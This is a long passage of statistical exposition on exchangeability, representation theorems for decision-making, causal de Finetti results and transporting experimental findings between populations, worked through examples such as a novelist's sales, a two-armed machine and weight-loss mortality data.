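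The options have no probabilities. Before deciding, the novelist doesn't know which option they will take, but deliberation ends with them taking one, whereas they remain uncertain about sales even after building a good model. Since the choice has no probability, Bayes' rule never applies to it. The model that imitated an expert with two boxes went wrong by applying Bayes' rule to its own choice.

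In a decision model, a variable is unaffected by the choice if it has the same distribution under every option, as the novelist's past sales do. The choice usually does affect the recorded action, because trying to write a romance makes the label "romance" more likely, though not certain.

### One response function for every trial

To connect the records to the new book, the novelist could assume that all the books have conditionally independent and identical responses. This means that a single unknown response function H gives the distribution of outcomes for each recorded action, in every trial and under every option. Once we know H and the action in a trial, the other trials provide no more information about its outcome. If D_i is the recorded action in trial i, Y_i is the outcome and h is the true response function, then

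$$P_\alpha(Y_1=y_1,\dots,Y_n=y_n\mid D_1=d_1,\dots,D_n=d_n,\,H=h)=\prod_{i=1}^n h(y_i\mid d_i)$$

for every option α. With only one possible action, this is the familiar assumption that trials are IID given an unknown rate.

For the novelist, the recorded action is the genre together with the writer's average sales. Suppose that among writers with the novelist's average, romances sell 6,000 copies on average and science fiction sells 4,000. A novelist who tries to write a romance has a 90 per cent chance that the book is labelled a romance, and one who tries to write science fiction has a 5 per cent chance of the same label. Expected sales are then 5,800 copies for trying to write a romance and 4,100 for trying to write science fiction.

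The novelist didn't need to know anything else about the consequences of either option. Under this assumption, every option that changes the genre works as an intervention on genre. But that includes the trick on the bookseller's software, so a science fiction book filed under romance would also have expected sales of 6,000 copies.

### A machine with two arms

De Finetti replaced the unknown success rate with a judgment about reordering trials. Johnston and colleagues use a gambling machine to show that the obvious counterpart here is too strong. It requires that swapping two trials, each with its action and outcome, leaves the probabilities of the outcomes given the actions unchanged.

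One of the machine's two arms always pays $100 and the other never pays. The agent doesn't know which arm pays and gives each a probability of one half. It then watches two people play once each, but can see only which arms they pull. The first player knows which arm pays and pulls it, while the second doesn't know and picks at random.

Suppose the first player pulls arm 0 and the second pulls arm 1. The agent infers that arm 0 is the good one, so the person who pulled arm 1 certainly won nothing. If the players swap arms, the agent infers that arm 1 is the good one, so whoever pulled it certainly won $100. The swap changes the probability of winning on arm 1 from 0 to 1, although the machine responds to both players in the same way.

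The swap matters only because the first player's choice reveals how the machine works. If the agent already knew which arm pays, the choice would add nothing, and anyone pulling that arm would win. Exchange commutativity therefore requires the symmetry to hold only given some auxiliary variable W, which here is the identity of the good arm. For two trials, the condition is

$$P_\alpha(Y_1=a,\,Y_2=b\mid D_1=c,\,D_2=d,\,W)=P_\alpha(Y_2=a,\,Y_1=b\mid D_2=c,\,D_1=d,\,W),$$

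and it must hold in the same way for any finite reordering of more trials. The agent need not observe W.

The example doesn't specify why the first player always wins. The player may know which arm is good, or choosing an arm may somehow cause it to pay from then on. Both explanations lead to the same predictions for the second player.

### Payments that cause inflation

Exchange commutativity allows interference between trials. In an example from Johnston and colleagues, giving one person $100 makes that person $100 richer, but giving everyone $100 raises prices, and the real effect on each person then depends on how much money they had before.

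Suppose half the people in a large country have $100 each, the other half have $900 each, and prices rise in proportion to the total amount of money. Giving everyone $100 raises the total, and therefore prices, by 20 per cent. Someone who had $100 now has $200, which buys what $167 bought before, so they are $67 richer. Someone who had $900 now has $1,000, which buys what $833 bought before, so they are $67 poorer.

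The symmetry holds here because swapping two people, along with their wealth and payments, changes nothing. But an agent that has only studied payments to a few individuals would be badly wrong about the effects of paying everyone.

The missing condition is locality, which requires that, given W and the actions in the first i trials, the outcomes of those trials do not depend on any later action. Locality alone still allows earlier actions to affect later outcomes. In another of the researchers' examples, an experimenter tosses a coin for step 1 and then either copies the result as the outcome of step 2 or tosses a second coin. Each step comes up heads half the time whatever the experimenter does, but the choice at step 1 determines whether the two results must match. Together with locality, exchange commutativity rules out such effects, because reordering the trials turns earlier actions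 into later ones.

Locality doesn't imply exchange commutativity either. In a greenhouse whose heating is failing, each plant may respond only to its own feed and still do worse than the plant before it.

A model that meets both conditions with the same W has input–output contractibility. Johnston and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to requiring that any two selections of trials with the same sequence of actions have the same joint probability of outcomes given W, whatever happens in the trials outside them. For example, the outcomes of seaweed on plant 1 and kelp on plant 2 must have the same joint probability given W as the outcomes of seaweed on plant 7 and kelp on plant 40.

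Johnston and colleagues describe the symmetry that Saarela and colleagues proposed as the expectation that an experiment would give the same results if it were altered by exchanging the patients along with their treatments. Input–output contractibility involves only rearranging and selecting recorded pairs, so an agent can state it without describing a hypothetical experiment.

### Sorting the outcomes into a table

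The representation theorem in the paper states that input–output contractibility, for some W, is equivalent to conditionally independent and identical responses. It has three side conditions:

- The possible actions can be listed, so a continuous range of doses has to be rounded.
- Every action is certain to occur infinitely often, whichever option the agent takes.
- Once we know the response function and the action in a trial, the actions in other trials provide no further information about its outcome.

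The proof sorts the outcomes by action. Suppose the first six plants receive seaweed, kelp, kelp, seaweed, seaweed and kelp.

| Use of the feed | Seaweed | Kelp |
|---|---|---|
| First | thrived (plant 1) | died (plant 2) |
| Second | thrived (plant 4) | thrived (plant 3) |
| Third | died (plant 5) | thrived (plant 6) |

The argument then has three steps:

1. By input–output contractibility, reordering the entries within any column leaves the joint probability of the table unchanged, given W. The outcomes of any series of actions also have the same distribution as the entries we get by taking one from each row, in the column for that action.
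2. The rows are therefore exchangeable. Every action occurs infinitely often, so the table never runs out of rows, and de Finetti's theorem applies. Given the long-run frequencies in the columns, the rows are independent and identically distributed.
3. Those long-run frequencies form the response function H. Taking one entry from each row gives independent outcomes, each with the distribution that H assigns to its action.

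Every entry in the table is something that happened, and the first row describes two different plants. The table differs in both ways from the similar-looking tables of potential outcomes that some causal researchers use, which list how each plant would do under every feed. Johnston and colleagues don't assume that the observed entries can be read as potential outcomes.

An agent that doesn't know H averages over the possibilities, as de Finetti's agent does over success rates:

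$$P_\alpha(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)=\int \prod_{i=1}^n h(y_i\mid d_i)\,d\mu_\alpha(h\mid d_1,\dots,d_n).$$

The weights μ_α may depend on the actions. In the machine example, seeing the first player pull arm 1 moves all the weight to the response function under which arm 1 pays. If the actions carry no information about the response function, the weights are the same for every series of actions. The physicists Barrett and Leifer (2007) had already proved a theorem for this simpler case in *The de Finetti theorem for test spaces*. They assume that reordering trials makes no difference and that no choice of action in some trials affects the outcome probabilities in the others. They suggest that the second assumption may be part of what we mean by calling trials separate.

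A related result covers experiments that come to an end. Christandl and Toner (2007), in *Finite de Finetti theorem for conditional probability distributions describing physical theories*, consider k trials out of a symmetric set of n with no influence between trials. If there are c possible actions, the distance between the agent's probabilities and the nearest mixture of response functions is at most

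$$\frac{c\,k(k-1)}{n}.$$

For ten plants out of 10,000, the bound is 0.045 with five feeds and would be 0.009 with one. The bound is higher for five feeds because a complete row needs one plant for each feed, so 10,000 plants fill only 2,000 rows. An agent learning about more actions needs more trials for the same accuracy.

### Actions that depend on earlier outcomes

The theorem's third side condition excludes much of what real agents do. It fails for the agent that switches feeds whenever a plant dies, because using seaweed again shows that the last seaweed plant survived. It can also fail for the novelist's records if some writers changed genre after a book failed. Johnston and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to such cases.

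The table still makes sense when the agent adapts. Bandit researchers often imagine it filled in before the agent starts. *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime* (2021) describes two ways to read such a table. In a random table, an agent that uses kelp on day 9 sees the ninth entry in the kelp column. In a reward stack, it sees the next unused entry in that column. If the entries are all independent, with one distribution per column, both readings give the same probabilities. The probabilities can differ if the distribution changes down the column. In a random table, a feed that goes stale with time deteriorates even when nobody uses it, whereas an entry in a stack stays the same until the agent reaches it.

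*Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2026) points out that the stack has the advantage of separating the randomness of the rewards from the choice of actions. The agent's policy only decides which entries to reveal, but the number it reveals can still depend on their values. Suppose a feed works half the time, and an agent tries it a second time only if the first plant thrives. The observed success rate is 0 with probability 1/2, and 1/2 or 1 with probability 1/4 each, so it averages 0.375 instead of 0.5. *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) deals with this with an error bound that holds simultaneously for every number of entries above some minimum, so it still applies when the rewards influence how many entries the agent reveals.

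These methods assume a table with suitable columns, whereas Johnston and colleagues want a symmetry that justifies using such a table. Christandl and Toner's result helps with part of the problem. When no action influences other trials, their bound covers strategies in which an experimenter sees one outcome before choosing the next action. But it applies only when the experimenter sets the actions from outside, so it doesn't cover records of people whose choices also reflect what they knew about the response function.

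*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) treats the agent's uncertainty as coming from missing outcomes that its actions could reveal. A sequence model fills in these outcomes one at a time, each based on the real and generated outcomes before it. Repeating this many times shows how uncertain the agent should be about, for example, the average result of an action. The method doesn't require exchangeable outcomes, but the sequence model must give correct probabilities for whole series of outcomes, so the agent needs grounds for trusting the model on a new case.

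An agent can predict the next outcome correctly and still not know which experiment is worth trying. A fair coin and a coin that always lands on the same unknown side both have a 0.5 chance of heads on the next toss. One toss of the second coin reveals how it will land every time, while a toss of the fair coin reveals nothing about later tosses. An agent that predicts only the next toss can't detect this difference.

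### When the agent's own experience adds nothing

Even if nobody's choices depended on earlier outcomes, the novelist would have a reason to reject the symmetry. Under the theorem's conditions, any endless part of the record reveals the same response function, provided that every action keeps occurring in it. Johnston and colleagues conclude that two such records must lead to the same prediction for any trial outside them. If A and B are the sets of trials in the two records, and trials i and j lie outside A and B respectively, then

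$$P_\alpha(Y_i\mid D_i,\ \text{record of }A)=P_\alpha(Y_j\mid D_j,\ \text{record of }B)$$

whenever the two trials have the same action and the two records have the same contents. It makes no difference whose trials they are. The need for endless records comes from W. In a short record, one person's choice may reveal much more than another's, as it did with the machine, but in an endless record the outcomes have already revealed everything that the choices could.

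Suppose the novelist writes 1,000 books and wants to predict the sales of one of them using an endless supply of records about other people's books. Anyone who accepts the symmetry has to make the same prediction whether or not they also use the results of the novelist's other 999 books.

Suppose that among writers with the novelist's average sales, 60 per cent of romances sell more than 5,000 copies. Only 100 of the novelist's 500 romances have sold that well, but their science fiction has raised their average. Common sense suggests that their next romance has about a 20 per cent chance of selling more than 5,000 copies, but the symmetry requires 60 per cent. The novelist would have to attribute their record to bad luck, though the chance of luck that bad is less than 1 in 10^70.

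Johnston and colleagues consider this unreasonable because a writer's own past books, written under similar conditions, are likely to be a better guide than strangers' books written under unknown conditions. They also point out that researchers who have both experimental and observational data don't treat the two as interchangeable, but study how well one predicts the other, for instance in advertising.

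Genre and average sales might still turn out to be all that matters, but the novelist shouldn't assume this from the start, because even a small doubt makes their own results relevant. Suppose the novelist is 90 per cent sure that the general rate of 60 per cent applies to them, and thinks that if it doesn't, their own rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After ten romances, two of which sell more than 5,000 copies, their confidence in the general rate falls to 51 per cent. They should then give the next romance a 43 per cent chance of selling that many. A novelist who was certain of the symmetry would still say 60 per cent, even after ten failures in a row.

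For some systems, certainty of this kind is close to reasonable. A light switch responds the same way to anyone who flicks it, and a function in a computer program returns the same result for the same input. Engineers build these systems to be regular, so someone who has watched a thousand strangers use a switch has little to gain from a thousand trials of their own. Even here, the record has to include every input that affects the result. If the function also reads the computer's clock, calls with the same visible input can give different results. Books and human health weren't designed to be regular. Some natural systems may respond just as consistently as a switch, but an agent usually doesn't know in advance which variables it would have to record.

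The criticism applies to pairs that the agent can observe. *Statistical Causal Modelling and Decision Theory*, Johnston's doctoral thesis, shows that causal diagrams and potential-outcome models also rely on a shared response function, but that its inputs include unrecorded variables. If the novelist's skill at romance is one of these, two books with the same genre and the same average sales may belong in different columns of the table, so the novelist no longer has to treat strangers' books as equivalent to their own. But without knowing which column each book belongs in, the novelist can't read the response function off the records, and needs a further assumption, such as precedent, to learn from them.

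## Assuming that whatever the agent can do has been done before

Even if a single response function holds for every book, the novelist can't tell which past books match their own when the records omit something relevant, such as skill at the genre. To learn from such records, the novelist has to make a further assumption.

Let X be the recorded part of a trial's circumstances, E the hidden part, and Y the outcome. A shared response function for E and X isn't enough by itself, because the agent's action might produce a value of E that never occurs in the records. One familiar remedy is to assume a perfect intervention, which sets X, leaves the overall distribution of E as it was, and makes the two independent. Johnston and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they call precedent. If c marks the agent's own trial and i a recorded one, then for every option α and every combination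 of e and x,

$$P_\alpha(E_c=e,\,X_c=x\mid H)>0\;\Longrightarrow\;P(E_i=e,\,X_i=x\mid H)>0.$$

Here H stands for the long-run frequencies of everything in the recorded trials, including the hidden part. The assumption is that the first distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the second, which means roughly that whatever the agent can do in any circumstances, somebody has done before in those circumstances.

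With precedent, the chance of outcome y in the agent's own trial, when X = x, is

$$\sum_e P(y\mid x,e)\,P_\alpha(e\mid x).$$

The first factor is the same as in the records, but the weights may differ, and the agent observes neither. Suppose 60 per cent of romances by writers with the novelist's average sales sell more than 5,000 copies. Every such writer may have a 60 per cent chance of success, or 60 per cent of them may always succeed and the rest never, in which case the novelist's own chance could be 0 or 1. Precedent alone excludes only outcomes that have no chance of occurring in the records at that value of X.

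Precedent is therefore a much weaker assumption than treating strangers' books as interchangeable with the novelist's own. It is like assuming that the data are interchangeable but part of each trial's description has been lost. The novelist's own earlier books are evidence about the missing part, so they stay relevant however many strangers' books there are.

### Equal mortality at equal weight

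To learn more, the agent needs a particular pattern in the records. In Johnston and colleagues' example, a person wonders whether managing their weight would help them live longer. The records show whether each person went to a dietician, sports coach, general practitioner, weight-loss surgeon or nobody (Z), their body mass index (X), and whether they died during a long follow-up (Y). They don't show how or why each person controlled their weight (E).

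The groups presumably differ in these hidden respects. Suppose that at one body mass index, mortality is 10 per cent after dieting and 20 per cent after surgery. If 80 per cent of the dieticians' clients at that index dieted, 80 per cent of the surgeons' clients had surgery, and the rest of each group used the other method, mortality is 12 per cent among the dieticians' clients and 18 per cent among the surgeons'. If the groups instead have the same mortality at every body mass index, how people reached their weight appears not to matter.

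Theorem 4.7 in the paper gives conditions under which this inference is valid:

- A single response function gives the distribution of Y for each combination of X and E, both in the records and in the agent's own trial. The recorded trials are exchangeable, and every variable has separate, countable values.
- The agent's actions have precedent.
- In the long run of the records, Y is independent of Z once we know X.
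- The agent's beliefs about how X depends on E and Z are spread out smoothly, even once it knows how common each hidden circumstance is in each group and how the outcome depends on everything else. Any set of possibilities with zero volume gets probability zero. The paper calls this absolute continuity of conditionals.

Under these conditions, the pairs of X and Y share one response function across the records and the agent's own trial. The person may then treat their own weight control as an intervention on weight. They need to know how each option would change their weight, and can learn the response to weight from the records.

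The proof has three steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, mortality at weight x in group z is an average of P(y | x, e) over the hidden circumstances, with weights proportional to P(x | e, z)P(e | z). Equal mortality in two groups is therefore a polynomial equation in the numbers P(x | e, z).
2. If mortality at weight x differed between two hidden circumstances, a small change in those numbers would break the equation. Its solutions would have zero volume, and so zero probability. Mortality at weight x must therefore be the same in every hidden circumstance in the records.
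3. By precedent, those circumstances include every one the person could bring about at weight x, so the same mortality applies to them.

The novelist had good reason not to assume this symmetry at the start. Here the agent concludes that the symmetry holds only after observing an independence that could have failed.

### Mechanisms that are not tuned to each other

The last of the four conditions excludes coincidences. Suppose that at a given weight, healthy dieters have a 5 per cent risk of death, surgery adds 5 percentage points, and poor health adds 10. All the dieticians' clients diet, and 40 per cent of them are healthy. All the surgeons' clients have surgery, and 90 per cent of them are healthy. Mortality is then 11 per cent in both groups, even though surgery is worse for everybody. A small change in the proportions would make the groups differ. If 85 per cent of the surgeons' clients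 were healthy, for example, their mortality would be 11.5 per cent.

People usually dismiss such a balance by appealing to the principle of independent mechanisms, which holds that the processes producing causes and those producing their effects are not tuned to each other. Johnston and colleagues use a version in which the numbers describing different mechanisms have a joint probability density, so any exact relationship between them has probability zero. They also assume that missing causal links are common. An agent that sees exactly equal mortality can then explain it either by the hidden circumstances having no effect on mortality at a given weight, which had a positive prior probability, or by an exact balance, which had a prior probability of zero.

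This argument still requires causal knowledge, because it assumes that the practitioner and the hidden circumstances influence weight and not the reverse, but it doesn't require a separate assumption about interventions. Standard causal models assume both that mechanisms are independent and that actions work as interventions. The theorem derives the second assumption from the first, together with precedent and an observed independence.

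### Ways the inference can fail

Sometimes people do tune mechanisms to each other. If surgeons accept only as many unhealthy patients as will keep their death rate equal to the dieticians', the two rates are equal by design. Equal death rates are also uninformative if nearly all the patients ended up dieting, whichever practitioner they saw.

Real data can show only approximate independence, and near-balances aren't so improbable. Suppose the agent starts with a 10 per cent belief that the method of weight control doesn't matter. If the method does matter, the agent thinks the difference in mortality between two groups is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10 percentage points. Learning that the difference is within 1 point of zero raises the agent's belief that the method doesn't matter to 53 per cent, and learning that it is within 0.1 points raises it to 92 per cent. Johnston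 and colleagues cite earlier work showing that near-independences can be common in systems with many causal links. They suggest limiting how far an action may change the mix of E and X, but leave open whether this would give a useful theorem.

Actions can also have side effects. Suppose that 20 per cent of people smoke, whatever their weight or practitioner, and that at one weight 20 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers die. Every group at that weight then has a mortality of 12 per cent, and a perfect intervention on weight would leave mortality at 12 per cent. But a person who takes up smoking to lose weight has a 20 per cent risk. The action has precedent, since the records include smokers at that weight. The smoothness condition fails because smokers and non-smokers have exactly the same distribution of weights. This case is awkward for the theorem because its defence relies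 on missing links being common, and here the link between smoking and weight is missing. The 12 per cent figure would also mislead a person who already smokes, even if they did nothing unusual.

The novelist has a similar difficulty. Even if the records show the required pattern, with sales independent of who wrote the book given its genre, the novelist must still believe there is a hidden E that covers everything relevant, influences genre, and has precedent. Johnston and colleagues don't find a fully satisfactory way to decide when such an E exists.

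Finally, the action may be new. Removing a limb lowers a person's weight, but nobody does it for that purpose, so equal mortality among the clients of dieticians and surgeons gives no information about the effect of doing so. The trick on the bookseller's software also lacks precedent. Since E is hidden, the agent can't check for precedent directly and has to judge whether people with similar abilities and information have faced the same decision.

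### Comparisons with experiments

Because the theoretical case is incomplete, Johnston and colleagues propose an empirical test. Researchers would look for datasets in which some Z comes before X and is related to it, and Y is approximately independent of Z given X. Where reliable experiments on X also exist, they could check whether Y depends on X in the same way in the experiments as in the datasets.

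Comparisons of observational and experimental estimates give mixed results. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (*Close Enough?*, 2022) analysed 663 randomized advertising experiments at Facebook. They tried to recover each ad's effect without the experimental control group, by comparing users who saw the ad with users who were eligible but didn't see it. They used two statistical methods to adjust for more than 5,000 recorded features of each user. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which ads raised the number of people taking an action.

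| Action | Experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The researchers blame the data more than the methods. Facebook uses auctions to choose who sees each ad, and those auctions rely on details it doesn't normally keep, so the reasons for each choice remain hidden.

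Adjustment worked much better in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017), a study of how Facebook users influence what their friends share. Simple comparisons overstated this influence by 320 per cent. Adjusting for a measure of closely related past behaviour removed 91 per cent of the bias, while common variables such as demographics removed little. Adjusting for over 3,700 past behaviours removed more than 97 per cent. Both teams had thousands of variables, so success seems to depend on whether those variables capture why people were exposed.

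Neither study sorted its cases by whether the independence in the theorem held. Huber and Kueck (2022), in *Testing the identification of causal effects in observational data*, do test for such a pattern. They show that, under a causal structure common in applied research, if Z is independent of the outcome given the treatment and some recorded characteristics, then no hidden factor confounds the treatment. They applied the test to the effect of having children on women's employment, with the sexes of the first two children as Z. The independence largely failed, which is evidence against using those records with the modest set of characteristics they considered. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) sets up the same test with random assignment to Job Corps, an American training programme, as Z. An agent could use such tests to reject unsuitable records, but records that pass may still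 disagree with experiments.

Experiments on yeast genes come closer to testing predictions about new actions. *Causal Dantzig* (2017) describes data on gene activity in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples that each lacked one gene. Researchers held out each deletion in turn and used the rest to predict which other genes it would affect. The four predictions their method selected most often all matched strong effects in the held-out data. These four successes are encouraging, but they don't show how reliable the weaker predictions are.

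### Separate parameters for cause and effect

Johnston and colleagues assume the direction of some causal links. Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, show that exchangeable data can sometimes reveal the direction. Their theorem concerns an endless sequence of pairs (X, Y), each value being yes or no, that meets two conditions:

1. The pairs are exchangeable.
2. Once we know X in the first n trials, X in the next trial gives no information about Y in the first n.

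The joint probability then has the form

$$P(\text{record})=\left(\int\prod_{i} p(x_i\mid\theta)\,d\mu(\theta)\right)\left(\int\prod_{i} p(y_i\mid x_i,\psi)\,d\nu(\psi)\right).$$

Two hidden parameters replace de Finetti's single one. The first, θ, governs X, the second, ψ, governs how Y responds to X, and the two are statistically independent. Their independence gives the principle of independent mechanisms an exact meaning. This condition is stronger than theorem 4.7 needs, because parameters with a smooth joint distribution can still be correlated.

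Their example is a hospital in which a patient's symptoms lead a doctor to a diagnosis. To add some numbers, suppose that the share of a hospital's patients who have a cough is equally likely to be 20 or 80 per cent. Its doctors usually diagnose flu in patients who cough and not in the others, but sometimes they do the opposite. How often they do so is equally likely to be 10 or 40 per cent of the time, independently of how common coughs are. We see two patients from each of many hospitals.

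If the second patient has a cough, their chance of a flu diagnosis is 0.75, whether or not the first patient has a cough. But if the second patient has a flu diagnosis, their chance of having a cough is 0.80 if the first patient also has the diagnosis and 0.68 if not. The first patient's diagnosis is evidence about how common coughs are in that hospital and how its doctors behave, and both affect the inference from diagnosis to cough. This asymmetry shows that coughs lead to diagnoses.

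Identically distributed data from a single known distribution would not have this asymmetry. Other patients would be irrelevant in both directions, and we can always write the probability of a pair as either P(x)P(y | x) or P(y)P(x | y). In *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that for two variables, variation in one of the parameters between settings is enough to identify the causal direction. For example, if every hospital's doctors went against the cough 25 per cent of the time, differences in how common coughs are would still reveal the direction.

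Guo and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with two trials per setting and between 100 and 4,000 settings. The share of correct directions approached 100 per cent as the number of settings grew. They generated 10,000 settings to recover the links among three variables, and 100,000 for four variables. The method also assumes that no hidden factor affects both variables and that no dependences cancel exactly. An agent with one greenhouse can't use the method, because it has seen only one value of θ and one of ψ.

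Other researchers have turned the same idea into checks for hidden confounders. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* describes one by Karlsson and Krijthe that compares two people from the same setting. If nothing hidden confounds the treatment, the second person's treatment should not help predict the first person's outcome once we know the first person's treatment and both people's characteristics. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) compares whole settings instead. In each setting, researchers estimate how treatment depends on people's characteristics and how outcomes depend on treatment and characteristics. They then test whether the two sets of estimates vary independently across settings. If they don't, the cause may be a hidden confounder or some other link between how treatments are assigned and how outcomes arise.

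### What an intervention in one trial implies for the others

Suppose we ask the first patient to fake a convincing cough. How likely is a flu diagnosis? Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Finetti*, show that when no hidden factor affects both variables, the answer depends on what happened to other patients:

$$P(Y_1\mid do(X_1=x),X_2,Y_2)=P(Y_1\mid X_1=x,X_2,Y_2).$$

Before we see anyone else, the chance is 0.75. If the second patient's diagnosis matched their symptoms, it rises to 0.78. If it didn't, the chance falls to 0.66, because a mismatch makes it more likely that these doctors often give diagnoses that don't fit the cough. With independent trials and a known ψ, it would stay at 0.75.

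The imposed cough is not evidence about how common coughs are, so the intervention removes the factor p(x₁ | θ) from the formula. The resulting diagnosis is still evidence about ψ. Ortega and colleagues' rule for a model that imitates an expert treats the model's own actions the same way.

An urn with two compartments illustrates the result. Each compartment starts with one white and one black ball. In every round, a hidden mechanism draws a ball from each side and reports X = 1 if the left ball is black and Y = 1 if the two colours differ. The experimenter works out both colours from X and Y, returns the balls, and adds another of the same colour to each side. After eight rounds with X = 1 and Y = 0, each side holds nine black balls and one white. If someone now secretly swaps the drawn left ball for a white one, the chance that Y = 1 is 0.9. Without the earlier rounds, it would have been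 0.5.

According to the formula, an imposed X has no effect on other trials, so the chance of drawing a black ball on the left in the next round should still be 0.9. But the experimenter doesn't know about the swap, mistakes the imposed value for a natural one, and adds a white ball to the left side, which lowers the chance to 9/11, or about 0.82. This is interference between trials, which the formula doesn't describe.

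In simulations with two trials from each setting, Guo and colleagues compared their method with a standard one that treats all trials as independent. The standard method still had a substantial error with unlimited data, even when the researchers gave it the correct causal direction. The new method's error fell almost to zero as the number of settings grew.

### Exchangeability and real cause–effect pairs

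All the data in these simulations came from the model under test. In *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) use the Tübingen collection of 108 real datasets, in which experts know which variable is the cause. One example pairs the altitude and temperature of cities. They judge that 74.4 per cent of the collection is better described as exchangeable than as IID, because that portion probably involves hidden variables with unknown distributions.

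They then generated artificial datasets. For each one, a program drew the hidden parameters once, including the type of curve linking cause to effect, and used them to produce every pair in that dataset. Nine existing methods for finding causal direction performed similarly on the artificial and the real data. Their accuracy differed by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 18 points for four older artificial collections. A neural network, SynthNN, trained only on the new artificial data, found the right direction in 67.0 per cent of the real cases on average. The best existing method reached 71.5 per cent, and guessing would be right about half the time.

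This is weaker support for exchangeability than the researchers suggest. They weighted the types of artificial data so that the nine methods would score as they do on the Tübingen collection. They left each method out of the weighting before measuring its gap, so the 5-point gap allows for this, but they also chose one setting of the weighting procedure to improve SynthNN's results. More importantly, each Tübingen dataset gives only one draw of the hidden parameters, so it can't show the dependence between trials that separates cause from effect in the causal de Finetti theorem. SynthNN works from an image of each dataset's scatter plot, and must be relying on the shape of the points.

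## Carrying results to settings that differ in known ways

Two hospitals can differ in how common coughs are even if their doctors diagnose flu in the same way. An agent that knows which parts of two settings differ can use experiments in one to predict effects in the other. Researchers call this transport. Unlike basic partial pooling, it corrects for the specific differences the agent knows about.

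### Marking what may differ

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, consider how to apply the results of a randomized experiment in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. They start from a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Here the treatment affects the outcome, and age affects both the outcome and who chooses the treatment. They turn this graph into a selection diagram by adding nodes, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the cities. A variable's mechanism is the process that determines its value, including any unrecorded influences.

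Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming invariance. If only age has a mark, the researcher assumes that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. A researcher who marks every variable assumes nothing about what the cities share, and so can't carry any result over. A mark on the treatment alone doesn't prevent the result from being carried over. People in the two cities may choose the treatment for different reasons, but random assignment in Los Angeles removed the influence of those choices.

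Let x be the treatment, y the outcome and z a person's age. An asterisk marks probabilities in New York, and s\* stands for the fact that we are in New York. Splitting the population by age gives

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z,s^*)\,P(z\mid do(x),s^*).$$

Two steps turn this into something we can calculate:

1. The outcome has no mark, so once we know a person's age and treatment, the city tells us nothing more about the outcome. We can drop s\* from the first factor.
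2. The treatment doesn't change anyone's age, so the second factor is the share of New Yorkers of age z.

The transport formula is therefore

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

The first factor comes from the experiment in Los Angeles, and the second could come from a census of New York. Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 in the young and 0.3 in the old. If Los Angeles is 70 per cent young, the average effect there is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16. If New York is 30 per cent young, the average effect there is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.24. Using the Los Angeles average in New York would underestimate the effect by a third.

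### Covariate shift and reweighting

This difference in age is an example of covariate shift. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) defines it as a change in the mix of measured characteristics that does not change the distribution of outcomes given those characteristics.

Researchers can also correct for covariate shift by reweighting the people in the experiment. In the example, each young participant gets a weight of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 and each old one a weight of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, which again gives an average effect of 0.24. With many characteristics, researchers usually estimate the weights from a model of who took part. According to *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026), the usual choice is to weight each participant by the odds that someone like them belongs to the target population rather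 than to the experiment.

Reweighting requires that the experiment could have included every kind of person found in the target population. If only 1 per cent of the participants were old, each old person would count 70 times, and the estimate would depend heavily on a few people. The recorded characteristics must also include everything that affects the outcome and is distributed differently in the two populations.

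Sometimes researchers have only averages for the target population. They can then weight the experiment's participants so that the averages match, but this works only if the weights have the right form. Suppose equal numbers of participants are aged 30, 50 and 70, while half the target population is 30 and half is 70. The average age is 50 in both, so matching the average would leave all participants equally weighted, even though nobody in the target population is 50. Matching the spread of ages as well would reveal the difference.

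*Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (2026) reviews nine causal methods. Five estimate the effect in the target population by adjusting for measured differences. The other four align the two populations' characteristics and then borrow information from the source population. These adjustments do not correct a conditional shift, in which people with the same measured characteristics respond differently in the two settings. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this happens whenever an unmeasured characteristic that alters the effect is more common in one setting than the other. An agent that can put an upper limit on the size of such a shift can still calculate sensitivity bounds. Replication projects test how often adjustment is enough in practice.

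### The same data, different formulas

Suppose the researchers in Los Angeles recorded language skills instead of age. Language skills don't affect the treatment or the outcome, but they are a proxy for age, which does. Assume half of Los Angeles residents are old and the effects are the same as before. New York has more fluent speakers than Los Angeles, and the table lists two possible reasons.

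| | Los Angeles | New York, if people become fluent younger | New York, if the population is older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are old | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| Fluent among the old | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fluent among the young | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Fluent overall | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| True average effect | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

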